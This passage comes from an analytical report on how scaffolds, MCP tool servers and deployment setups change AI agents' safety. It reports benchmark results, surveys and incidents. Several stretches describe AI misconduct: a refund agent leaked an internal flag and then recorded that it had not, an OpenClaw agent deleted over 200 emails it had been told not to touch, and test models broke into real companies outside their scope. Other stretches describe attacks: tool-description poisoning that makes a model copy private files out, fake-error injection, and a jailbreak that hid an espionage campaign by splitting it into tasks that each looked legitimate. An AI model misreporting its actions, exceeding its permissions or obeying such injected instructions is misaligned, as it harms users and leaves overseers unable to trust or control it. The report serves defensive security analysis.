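| DeepSeek V3.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
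| GPT-5.2 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | no data |

On sycophancy, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. A customer who read only the average would miss both changes.

Gringras offers a plausible but untested explanation. When a model splits up a sycophancy question, it sometimes copies the user's politics, values or opinions into the sub-questions. Final answers were sycophantic in 74.6% of the cases where this happened and 60.3% of the others. Opus copied such details in half of its runs and Llama 4 in a quarter. However, DeepSeek copied them most often and lost only 4.2 points, and the questions that invite copying may simply be harder.

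Llama 4's overall average rose slightly in map-reduce, but its refusal rate on the unsafe requests in XSTest and OR-Bench fell from 94.4% to 83.2%. For a developer worried about misuse, this is probably the most important result for that model, and it isn't visible in the average.

### How a large drop becomes half a percent

Gringras also calculated that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in the results and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. That 0.5% includes the 7.3-point drop, so scaffolds can matter even when they explain little of the overall variation.

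About 73.7% of answers are safe, so the variance of a single answer, counted as either safe or not, is 0.737 × 0.263, or about 0.194. The average safe rates in the four arrangements (75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%) have a variance of about 0.0009. Dividing the second variance by the first gives a rough estimate of a little over 0.4%, close to Gringras's figure. Most of the variation comes from individual questions being easy or hard, so even one extra failure in every 14 answers accounts for only a small share of the total.

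The share also leaves out effects that appear only in certain combinations. Gringras separately calculates that the pairing of scaffold and benchmark explains another 1.5%, about three times as much as the scaffold alone. The largest gap between the best and worst arrangements was 47.5 points, for DeepSeek on TruthfulQA.

Gringras estimated how reliably a single safety score combining all the results would rank the models if it used other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind. The estimate was 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so five models and four benchmarks are too few to tell whether the score would be worthless or very good. Gringras projects that using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the estimate only to 0.51.

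In the March version, the reliability estimate was exactly zero (with an interval from 0 to 0.752), and Gringras wrote that the models' safety rankings "reverse completely across benchmarks". That version used all 62,808 collected answers. Gringras later removed 2,696 of them, including 2,000 sycophancy answers that had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. In the March data, the scaffold accounted for 0.4% of the variation and the benchmark for 19.3%, and all three scaffolds reduced sycophancy. In the corrected data, only the multi-agent scaffold clearly reduces it, by 2.1 points. The main map-reduce result held after the correction, so it deserves more confidence than the reliability estimate.

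### What these benchmarks can't show

Bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal are proxies for the harms that frontier safety frameworks cover. Gringras didn't test help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or deliberate deception, partly because such tests could reveal new methods of attack. The 2-point result therefore isn't evidence about those harms.

Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, so the software might suit Opus in ways that are hard to detect. Without Opus in the data, the map-reduce loss shrinks to 5.6 points but remains clear, while the small losses from ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold are no longer statistically significant. A configuration error also limited the scaffolds to 1,024 output tokens per call, half of the 2,048 that Gringras had planned.

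Small bugs can create large apparent scaffold effects. While testing public frameworks, Gringras found a 48-point gap between two of them on questions about AI. The scoring code had counted the word "I", in answers that began "I can determine that...", as a choice of option I. After the correction, the gap was 15 points. A dramatic scaffold effect is therefore a reason to ask for some of the raw answers.

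The most important limitation for the importer is that these scaffolds barely resemble its assistant. None could send email, connect to outside services, retain information from earlier sessions or start running on its own.

### Agents with real tools and no attacker

In June 2026, the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes published a joint test with much more realistic tools. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues gave three unnamed models 12 office tasks, such as welcoming new employees, handling refunds and publishing a report. The agents used MCP servers for email, calendars, databases and files. The researchers tested whether the agents would leak passwords, customer details or company secrets while doing ordinary work, without anyone attacking them.

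The two institutes wrote their test software separately, but both used a ReAct loop and the same scoring criteria. In Singapore's version, for example, the simulated user talked to the agent directly, while in Korea's the agent had to call a tool to ask the user anything. The institutes kept such differences to see whether they would affect the findings. The table shows the share of runs that met every safety criterion and the share that met every criterion for doing the task correctly.

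| Tasks and model | Safe, Singapore's software | Safe, Korea's software | Correct, Singapore's software | Correct, Korea's software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's tasks, model A | 51.7% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| Singapore's tasks, model B | 100% | 98.3% | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's tasks, model C | 55.0% | 47.5% | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| Korea's tasks, model A | 46.4% | 40.0% | 71.4% | 70.0% |
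| Korea's tasks, model B | 60.0% | 52.9% | 74.5% | 66.7% |
| Korea's tasks, model C | 36.5% | 38.0% | 65.4% | 50.0% |

The safety rates of the two versions differ by 1.5 to 7.5 points. With about 60 runs in each cell, the standard error of such a difference can be around 9 points, so chance could explain all of these differences. Correctness varied more, by as much as 23 points for model B. Model B was the safest on both sets of tasks in both versions. Rebuilding the software around the same kind of loop therefore made no clear difference to safety, though 60 runs per cell could easily miss a real difference of 5 points.

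In one customer-service task, a pushy customer with a late order asks who the company's suppliers are and what they charge, which the agent has been told not to reveal. In Singapore's version, models A and C handled the order perfectly in every run but also broke at least one safety rule each time. In Korea's version, they were fully safe in at most 20% of runs. The importer's customers could ask the same thing, and a developer could discover the problem without guessing which scaffold the firm uses.

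Another agent, handling a refund, correctly noted that it mustn't tell the customer about an internal risk flag. It then sent the customer a message that included the flag, and recorded that it had not revealed the flag. Baek and colleagues conclude that evaluators should judge agents by their tool calls, since the agents' own accounts aren't reliable.

A scaffold that makes a model less competent can make it look safer, because an agent can avoid a leak by failing at the task. An agent that never sends an email can't put a password in it. Baek and colleagues therefore excluded from their safety rates any criteria that an agent never had the chance to break, and reported how many they excluded. For model C on Korea's tasks, the excluded share was 2.5% in Singapore's version and 19.1% in Korea's.

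### When a more capable agent finishes the harmful job

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 356 tasks with a real browser, command line, file system and messaging tool. The scaffold was OpenHands, a third-party, open-source agent platform. The same difficulty affects these results, because the paper tested no other scaffold for comparison.

An AI judge read each run and marked it unsafe if the agent did or attempted something harmful. Among the tasks where the agent got far enough to face a risk, the unsafe share ranged from 49% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 73% for o3-mini. Simple programs also checked whether harm had actually occurred, such as whether a file was gone. By this measure, o3-mini had the lowest unsafe share, at 32%, compared with 49% for Sonnet 4 and 52% for GPT-5.

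So the safest and least safe models nearly swap ranks depending on how safety is scored. One likely reason is that weaker agents often try to do something harmful and fail, while stronger ones succeed. A third-party scaffold builder who improves a badly behaved agent's error handling may therefore increase the harm it does without changing what the model tries to do.

The tasks are designed to tempt models into misbehaving, so the results don't imply that an ordinary office assistant would misbehave half the time. The models are also old. GPT-6 Astra misbehaved far less often in OpenAI's own workplace tests. The two sets of tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but at least some of the improvement is probably real.

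Earlier research mostly tested whether agents would obey users who wanted to do harm. AgentHarm, a benchmark from 2024, tests whether people can trick agents into multi-step tasks such as fraud or harassment. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents*, also from 2024, concluded that models trained to refuse harmful requests are easily jailbroken when used as browser agents. Both are now mainly of historical interest because models have changed so much since then.

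Newer models don't always refuse more often than older ones. In OpenAgentSafety, Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in 30% of tasks with a malicious user, and its successor, Sonnet 4, did so more often. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 was the least likely of the models it compared to refuse malicious requests in agent settings. A developer can't assume that last year's refusal results still hold, because a newer model may refuse more or less often.

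Refusing malicious users is also a poor predictor of how safely an agent behaves otherwise. Sonnet 3.7 had one of the lowest unsafe rates with malicious users, but the highest of all, 86%, when the user meant no harm and the situation itself was risky. In one such task, a fired employee asks the agent to make a private code repository public, and several models did it. The importer's assistant will face many more situations like this than requests for help with fraud.

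### Memory is still the largest gap

OpenAgentSafety runs every task in a fresh container, and Gringras left out memory. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a red-teaming study, did examine agents with persistent memory. Red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find ways it fails, is a good way to discover that something can go wrong, but a poor way to estimate how often it will or how much of the problem comes from the memory.

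Researchers could measure the effect of memory with a fairly simple experiment. They would run the same model with the same mailbox for 20 sessions, once with saved notes and once without, and plant one misleading email in the first session. If the agent with notes was still making mistakes in session 15 and the agent without them wasn't, the memory would be the cause. They could test the timer with a similar comparison, with and without a person who approves each action.

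### What to test when testing everything is impossible

Gringras reports that two common scaffolds have little average effect, and also recommends testing each model in each configuration. The finding and the recommendation are compatible because a particular customer uses one model in one scaffold, and the average may be badly wrong for that combination. The average is still useful to someone who doesn't know which model or scaffold a customer will use.

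Suppose 10,000 firms build agents on a model. For 9,500 of them the scaffold makes no difference, and for the other 500 it lowers the rate of safe behavior by 15 percentage points. The average loss is 0.75 points (0.05 × 15), which is within Gringras's 2-point margin. The 15-point drop is still a serious problem for the 500 firms, and if they all use the same open-source scaffold, one fix could help all of them.

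A developer can't run 10,000 evaluations, and it often can't see its customers' scaffolds. The small average effect is a good reason not to try to test them all. If a customer's scaffold passes the whole task and all the instructions to the model in a plain loop, the developer's own results are probably a reasonable guide to how the model ordinarily behaves, though nobody has shown this for catastrophic risks.

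Because models differ so much, a developer should test its own model in a few very different types of scaffold rather than rely on results from a rival's model or its own previous one. For models meant to work as agents, Gringras recommends testing direct use and at least one scaffold that splits up tasks. Adding a scaffold with a critic and a long-running agent with memory would cover more of what customers build. The amount of testing is manageable, since Gringras needed at most 10,468 answers per model for all four arrangements, far fewer than the number of tasks in OpenAI's simulated deployment of Astra.

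The developer should publish the results separately for each type of scaffold and each kind of behavior, because an average would hide cases that customers need to know about. Gringras notes that leading developers already use scaffolds when they test for dangerous capabilities, but not when they produce the standard scores on bias, sycophancy and truthfulness that they publish with a model.

The builder, in this case the importer, will always have to do some of the testing, because only it knows its own combination of instructions, tools and notes. It could write 20 awkward emails instead of 10,000 questions and check what the assistant tries to send. One email could come from a pushy customer who wants to know the supplier's prices.

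## Surveys of tool servers and open-source agents in use

The importer's 20 test emails would check its assistant against this week's version of the freight server. They would probably miss a strange instruction in one of the freight company's tool descriptions, and they can't show what the company will write there next month. The model's developer can't rule out either problem by testing the model, because both depend on someone else's software. Since 2025, researchers have surveyed thousands of tool servers to measure how common such problems are.

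### A tool description that gives orders

Suppose the importer adds a free currency converter from a public list of MCP servers. The tool's description covers converting dollars to euros, but it also includes an instruction for the model to read a private file on the firm's computer and copy the contents into an extra field of the request. When an employee asks for a conversion, the model reads the file with the scaffold's own file tool and fills in the field. The scaffold then sends the request, including the file's contents, to the converter's operator, and the employee receives a correct conversion.

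This is tool poisoning. A scan of the converter's code may find nothing wrong, because the attack is written in ordinary language.

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, tried such attacks on their own machines with four popular applications and three models, running each test five times. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed a hidden instruction to misuse the application's built-in tools in every run, and GPT-4o did so in 20% to 80% of runs, depending on the application. Gemini sometimes recognized the instruction as abnormal but carried it out anyway. False error messages worked even more often than false descriptions. In these attacks, the tool returns a fake error that requests extra information, which the model then fetches.

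A poisoned description can also affect tools that belong to someone else. The converter's description might include a statement that all mail now goes to a new address. The model would then send mail to that address through the importer's legitimate mail tool, without calling the converter.

These models are old, and newer ones resist hidden instructions much better. But the risk also depends on how often the servers that customers connect contain such instructions.

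### A server that changes later

The converter might also be safe when the importer installs it and become malicious a year later, once it has many users. Security researchers call this a rug pull. The operator of a remote server only has to change the program on its own computers, while a server that runs on the importer's computer can receive the change as an update. Li and Gao point out that a common command for starting MCP servers fetches the newest version every time if the user has set it to "latest", and that the four applications load new tool descriptions without checking them.

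An attacker may be someone other than a server's original operator. When someone deletes a GitHub account, others can claim the name after 90 days, but a registry may still list a server under it. Li and Gao found 212 listings whose account names anyone could have claimed. The owners of another 304 had renamed their accounts, so an outsider could take the old name and receive visitors meant for the original. In total, 516 listings were open to takeover, though Li and Gao don't report that anyone had taken one over.

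### How many servers are there?

Many entries in the public lists are not working software. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 17,630 entries from six marketplaces and removed placeholders, inactive forks (copies of other people's projects) and projects without working code. That left 8,401 valid projects, of which 8,060 were servers. On MCP Market, a large marketplace, only 26% of the server entries were valid.

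Guo and colleagues found 42% of projects in more than one marketplace, so Li and Gao's summer 2025 total of 67,057 servers across six registries must include many duplicates.

More recent totals measure other things. In May 2026, a scanning company counted more than 21,000 MCP addresses reachable over the internet, according to *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026). In August, Kraishan found 21,643 servers in the official public registry. The two numbers are close by coincidence, since many registered servers run only on a user's own computer and many reachable ones may not be in the registry.

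### Ordinary flaws in the code

Most of the problems the surveys found, such as passwords left in code or a tool that runs whatever text it receives, also occur in other software.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,899 open-source servers and reported that 7.2% contained general vulnerabilities. That percentage comes from 583 code repositories, 42 of which had a flaw that a standard code scanner could detect. Half of the 42 exposed credentials, such as the author's key for a paid service. A leaked key mostly endangers its owner, but it can endanger users too. Li and Gao found nine GitHub access tokens in the setup examples on one registry. Five were still valid, and a stranger could have used one to rewrite the owner's server.

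Li and Gao searched more narrowly, for tools in which text supplied by the model reaches a dangerous operation, such as running code or querying a database. Their scanner flagged 833 servers. They checked 41 of these by hand and confirmed 37.

Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the official registry and found at least one high-severity problem in 11.1%. Most of these servers accept connections without verifying who is connecting. Kraishan then checked samples by hand to learn how often the scanner was right and lowered the estimate to about 7.6%.

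The correction matters most for command injection, where an attacker gets a server to run commands of their choice. The scanner flagged 152 servers, or 1.06%. Only 7 of the 42 flagged cases that Kraishan checked (17%) were real, so the corrected rate is 0.18%, about a sixth of the raw figure.

In July 2026 Padilla confirmed 640 live servers, sent test requests to 414 of them and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting, so at most about 16% of the tested servers had one. Padilla also found that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard way of controlling who may log in, but this is not the share that are insecure. MCP makes OAuth optional, and a server that gives out weather forecasts may not need a login at all. Some of the others may control access in another way.

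### Poisoned descriptions are rare in the public lists

Hasan and colleagues also reported tool poisoning in 5.5% of servers. This figure is based on 73 servers, though later papers often repeat it next to the total of 1,899. The scanner for poisoned descriptions took a lot of manual work to set up, so the team drew a random sample of 83 servers and succeeded in scanning 73. They found potential poisoning in four. With a sample of that size, the result is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 13%.

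Li and Gao searched four of their six registries for suspicious wording and found it in 18 servers. Most were demonstrations, including one that its author made vulnerable on purpose for teaching. Five contained instructions for the model to use another tool, which could accidentally cause problems.

Kraishan found no poisoned descriptions. The paper puts the upper limit on the poisoning rate at 0.027%, calculated on all 14,353 servers. That limit seems too low, because the scanner could look for poisoning only in tool descriptions it had extracted from the code, and it extracted them from 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. Finding none in 4,238 would still put the rate below about 0.1%.

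So the importer is unlikely to pick up an openly poisoned tool by choosing a server at random from the official registry. But a pattern scanner misses instructions in disguised wording, and it can't detect a description that a remote server starts sending after the scan. An attacker would also try to steer people to a poisoned server rather than rely on random choice.

### Four in ten servers changed silently, mostly in their blurbs

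Kraishan mainly studied how servers change between versions. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had altered their description, software packages or network address, and 40.6% had done so silently, meaning that their registered identifiers stayed the same while the wording or destination behind them changed. Among the servers that changed, the median one first did so on the day it appeared.

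Most silent changes are probably harmless. Description changes affected 3,242 servers, while 370 servers moved to a different host. These descriptions are the short texts that introduce a server in the registry, not the tool descriptions that go to the model. Correcting a typo an hour after publishing counts as a silent change.

The official registry doesn't record tool descriptions. A server could rewrite every instruction it sends to the model without the change appearing in Kraishan's comparison of versions. The 40.6% therefore includes many trivial edits and omits the kind of change that would matter most to the importer.

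Silent change may still be a useful warning sign. The odds of a high-severity flaw were about three times as high for servers that had changed silently as for those that had not. Kraishan attributes both the silent changes and the flaws to hasty authors.

### Why the rates don't agree

| Survey | What it examined | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao | Servers from four registries, mid-2025 | Code scan; search for suspicious words | 833 with flaws; 18 with suspicious descriptions |
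| Hasan and colleagues | 583 repositories; 73 servers for poisoning | General code scanner; scanner made for MCP | 7.2% with flaws; 5.5% with potential poisoning |
| Guo and colleagues | 17,630 entries in six marketplaces | Filtering of invalid and low-value entries | 8,401 valid projects |
| Kraishan | 14,353 servers from the official registry | Pattern scan, corrected by hand checks | About 7.6% with high-severity flaws; no poisoning found |
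| Padilla | 414 live servers | Test requests | 68 vulnerabilities |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of denominator. Li and Gao scanned only four registries, and the totals they used to calculate their percentages add up to 31,058 servers. Their 833 servers are 2.7% of that total, but 1.2% of the 67,057 in the paper's summary.

The surveys' scanners also differ. Hasan and colleagues found exposed credentials in 3.6% of repositories. Kraishan's nearest category, careless handling of secrets, comes to 0.26% after correction, about a fourteenth as much. Servers may have improved in the year between the two surveys, but probably not by that much. Kraishan's scanner ignored example passwords from vendors' documentation, and the surveys defined a misplaced secret differently.

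The surveys also count different things as flaws. Hasan's 7.2% is mainly leaked keys, while Kraishan's 7.6% is mainly servers that strangers can access, so the two figures don't confirm each other and shouldn't be averaged.

### From a flaw in code to harm

A flaw in a server can hurt the importing firm only if the firm uses that server, an attacker can reach the flawed part, and the server holds something worth taking or has permission to do damage. The surveys mostly establish only that the flaw exists. Kraishan didn't run any of the servers. Padilla exploited some flaws on live systems, which shows that they work but isn't evidence of attacks by anyone else.

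Many of the flawed servers may have no users. Half of the servers that Kraishan scanned had no stars on GitHub, where a star is roughly a bookmark from another programmer. If 76 of 1,000 servers are flawed, the share is 7.6% whether nobody uses those 76 or one of them has 60% of all installations and puts most users in danger. A developer that wanted to know its customers' risk would need the installation figures.

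Lists of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities avoid false alarms because somebody has confirmed each case. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) lists 53 vulnerabilities across 45 servers. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers 24, of which 14 are rated Critical, the highest severity. People are more likely to report and publish serious flaws, so this sample doesn't show that most MCP flaws are critical.

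Code surveys can also understate harm, because a scanner that finds no flaws in a server's code can't detect whether the operator keeps every order number the server receives.

### The application in between

A poisoned description has to pass through the user's application before it reaches the model. In November 2025, Huang and colleagues tried four poisoning attacks on seven applications: reading private files, logging the user's other activity, creating a misleading link, and downloading and running a script.

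| Application | Model listed | Prevented | Partly succeeded | Fully succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor | Several, default settings | 0 | 0 | 4 |

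Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model, because the same model gave different results in different applications. They say every application except Gemini CLI ran the same model, but their list of versions gives other or unspecified models for Cursor and Langflow, the two with the worst results. This weakens their conclusion, because the experiment doesn't show how much of Cursor's failure was due to the application rather than the model.

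Some of the successes have little to do with security design. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test because they run in a text terminal, where the attack couldn't produce a clickable link. In several other cases, the model refused because of its training, not because of anything in the application. The script test results are also less clear-cut, since Cursor and Cline ran the script when explicitly told to.

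Five of the seven applications did not check tool descriptions when the user added a server, and the other two checked only partly, which is better evidence of a weakness in the applications themselves. Approval dialogs were of limited help because in Claude Desktop and the open-source coding assistant Cline, a user had to scroll sideways to see everything the tool was about to send. Cline did, however, recognize the attempt to read private files and explain the danger to the user, so an outside builder can add a protection that the model's developer didn't supply.

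Li and Gao found a simpler bug in Cursor. When two servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor always ran the one that came first in its list, even if the model had chosen the other. Testing the model would not have revealed this, because the model had chosen correctly. Cursor acknowledged the behavior and classified it as a functional issue.

Guo and colleagues found that 81% of the 341 client programs in their survey could connect to only one server. This limit prevents one server from interfering with another's tools, but the connected server could still interfere with the application's built-in tools.

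### What a listing tells the user

The registries in these surveys check very little. Anyone can publish a server in the official registry, and according to Kraishan, signing, proof of origin and automated malware review are largely absent, though older software registries have developed them. Li and Gao found that the marketplaces didn't reliably check whether a server's link still worked or whether its original owner still controlled the account. On npm, a general software registry, they found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only in an addition such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In 81% of the groups, the packages had different maintainers, so a user looking for a well-known service could easily install a stranger's version.

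Verification badges and popularity are poor substitutes for checking a server's security. *Stars Don’t Save You*, an analysis of 9,695 servers by the security company TrendAI, found that servers with a verification badge averaged nearly as many security issues as those without one. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's stars and its flaws. Popular servers did better than unpopular ones of the same size and age, but they also tend to contain more code, so there are more places for something to go wrong.

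Servers from official integrations looked safer than the others. Hasan and colleagues' general code scanner found no vulnerabilities in them, only in servers from the community or from the wider search of GitHub. The result doesn't cover poisoning, and a clean scan doesn't prove that a server is safe, but a small firm choosing between a company's own server and a volunteer's copy has some reason to prefer the company's.

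The model developers leave it to customers to check the servers they connect through the API. OpenAI states that it hasn't verified those servers. Anthropic lets builders pin a list of tools, but they must judge the list themselves before pinning it.

Kraishan proposes that the registry record tool descriptions for every version, and that applications ask the user again when a server moves to a different host. Both changes seem to require little effort compared with their benefit. Neither would stop an operator from changing what its own computers do with the data, so the importer would still have to decide which operators to trust.

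### When an agent like OpenClaw runs unattended

These problems are harder to notice in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that wakes every 30 minutes by default and keeps its memory in text files. The four applications in Li and Gao's tests ask the user to confirm each tool call unless the user turns on automatic running. An agent that works through the night can't rely on a user to confirm each call, so the sideways scrolling in Claude Desktop would not matter.

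A bad server may still affect an application after it is deleted. Li and Gao deleted servers from all four applications and then reopened earlier conversations. The models sometimes called deleted tools that still appeared in the old text, and the applications tried to run them. The calls failed, and the error message could then lead the model to choose the wrong tool for the user's request. A saved note could do more harm. If the currency converter caused the importer's assistant to record that all invoices should go to a new address, the note would still be in the memory file after the firm deleted the converter, and the assistant would read it again at the next turn.

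None of the surveys measured how often this happens. A model developer could test for it without knowing which servers its customers use. It could run OpenClaw with one poisoned server for a day, remove the server, and check what the agent does the next morning. The importer can lower its own risk more simply by connecting few servers, preferring those that the service's own company runs, pinning the versions it installs, and reading the assistant's notes whenever it removes a tool.

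## Incidents in which an outside party's setup changed what a model did

Incident reports start from something that happened, while surveys of tool servers can count flaws without finding anyone harmed by them. In the four incidents described here, someone other than the model's developer chose the tools, instructions or network access, and the developer neither planned nor wanted the result.

### An attack framework wrapped around Claude

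In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking operation that used Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

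The attackers wrote their own framework around Claude Code and connected it to hacking tools through MCP servers, so the third-party scaffold ran on top of the developer's own. After a person picked a target, the framework broke the attack into small technical tasks, gave them to separate Claude agents, tracked progress over several days and moved the attack from one phase to the next. People stepped in at a few points, such as before stolen passwords were used. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself.

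Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The attackers got around the training by posing as employees of legitimate security firms and by splitting the attack so that each task looked legitimate on its own. An agent that receives only a request to test some passwords can't tell whether it is working for the company that owns them. The workers in Gringras's map-reduce experiment also failed because they lacked information, but that scaffold left it out by accident.

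Whether the framework also added capability is harder to judge. The attackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools, and Anthropic describes their custom work as integration rather than novel capability. But the integration let Claude work on several targets at once and resume after interruptions, which must have made it more useful. Even with the framework, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

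In its summary of the case, Anthropic says its evaluations had already shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. But its full report describes no earlier test with a framework that hid an attack's purpose from the model.

Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity. It doesn't give a start date for the campaign, so how long detection took is unknown. Over the next ten days, it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and authorities. It also improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

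### An inbox cleanup that didn't wait for permission

Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected OpenClaw to her main inbox in February 2026. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". The agent had behaved well for weeks on a less important test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her main one. Yue described watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox" (Fortune, 2026). She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

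Yue attributed the incident to context compaction, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. When a long session fills the model's context, the scaffold condenses the conversation and continues from the shorter version. If that version keeps "clean up this inbox" but omits "don't act until I tell you", the model continues the task without the condition. Condensing the history contributed to GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, so a feature that raises a benchmark score can also drop a safety rule in a different setting.

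This explanation is plausible, but it rests on Yue's posts. She had also deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed something.

The agent was doing the same job as before, so its capability probably hadn't changed. But its exposure increased, because the new inbox was larger and contained important mail, and its conduct got worse. Yue noticed while it was happening. It isn't clear which company's model the agent was using, what that company had tested, or whether it did anything afterwards.

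Compaction would not have removed a rule written into the mail tool's code. If the tool can only mark messages for deletion, and a person has to confirm the batch in a separate program, the model cannot empty the inbox on its own, even if it loses every instruction it received.

### Security tests that reached real companies

Outside tests of hacking ability often use capture the flag, in which the model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. In 2026, models from several developers went beyond such simulations and acted on real systems. In an August 4 post, OpenAI (2026) described two cases, one at the UK's AISI and one at Irregular, a private testing company.

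AISI had deliberately left internet access on, so that agents could download tools as a real attacker would, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyber misuse. In its prompt, AISI identified the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds, but didn't explain how they could use the open internet. AISI counted 19 events in which agents overstepped. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and in one of these it used an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began. AISI contained the activity about an hour later and informed OpenAI six days after that.

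The problem at Irregular affected four developers. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers had invented a company name for a simulated target without realizing it matched a real domain. The environment also had internet access, although the instructions to OpenAI's models stated it didn't. In a few runs, models found the real website and broke into it, apparently believing it was part of the exercise.

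| Developer | Real organizations reached | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three | April to July | Last week of July | July 30 |
| OpenAI | One website | Not stated | July 29 | August 4 |
| Meta | One | Not stated | Late July | August 5 |
| Google | Three | May | Late July | September 18 |

These numbers may include the same organization more than once, because Irregular traces all four disclosures to a single test scenario and says that different models attacked the same domain.

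After OpenAI disclosed a separate incident in which its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three breaches. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor the victims had noticed them before that week. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Google initially kept quiet because it saw no damage, and confirmed its incidents only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

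It seems odd that Irregular didn't notice the incidents first, since it was running the tests and had the logs. Irregular says they were hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are full of hacking, and because the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, someone who read 500 complete logs at random would have about a 5% chance of finding an incident (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰). But an alarm for connections to unapproved addresses wouldn't have required anyone to read the logs, and AISI's experience suggests that monitoring the network can detect incidents much faster.

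The parties describe the cause differently. Meta called it "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Anthropic called it a misunderstanding with its testing partner (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*). A source told Sabin (2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*) that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If so, each side may have assumed that the other was responsible for the internet connection.

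The setups mainly changed which systems the models could reach. They don't seem to have made the models more capable, since Gemini got in by guessing passwords in one case and by using publicly posted credentials in the other two. Irregular's conclusion that the incident reveals nothing notable about any model's behavior seems too generous, because the models' instructions included the simulated target's internal addresses and a few models went to an outside domain anyway. Gemini's behavior also made a difference afterwards, because it stopped once it recognized that it had reached real companies.

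These tests were part of the developers' safety review. OpenAI promised to reconsider how it agrees with testers on scope, internet access, monitoring and stopping conditions. Anthropic's response included a temporary halt in training and tighter security, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Google contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. Meta promised a full retrospective. In a letter (2026), Senator Blunt Rochester's office questioned Meta's own containment and anomaly detection, even though the error had occurred at a contractor.

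### A mail tool that copied every message

In September 2025, a developer published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on the npm software registry. It let AI assistants send mail through Postmark, an email delivery service. Postmark was not involved. The security company Koi found that the developer had taken Postmark's genuine code from GitHub and published it under the same name. The first 15 versions worked normally, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to the developer's server.

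If the furniture importer had installed this version, its assistant would have used the tool to send a reply, the customer would have received it, and the tool would have reported success. The model would have behaved exactly as before, and only the exposure would have changed, through code that the model never receives.

The package's fifteen clean versions covered about two days. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to September 15 and the malicious version to September 17. A public warning followed on September 26, according to Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025). Koi, an outside security firm, noticed within those nine days because its scanner had flagged the new version. The author deleted the package when Koi contacted him, but that did not protect people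 who had already installed it.

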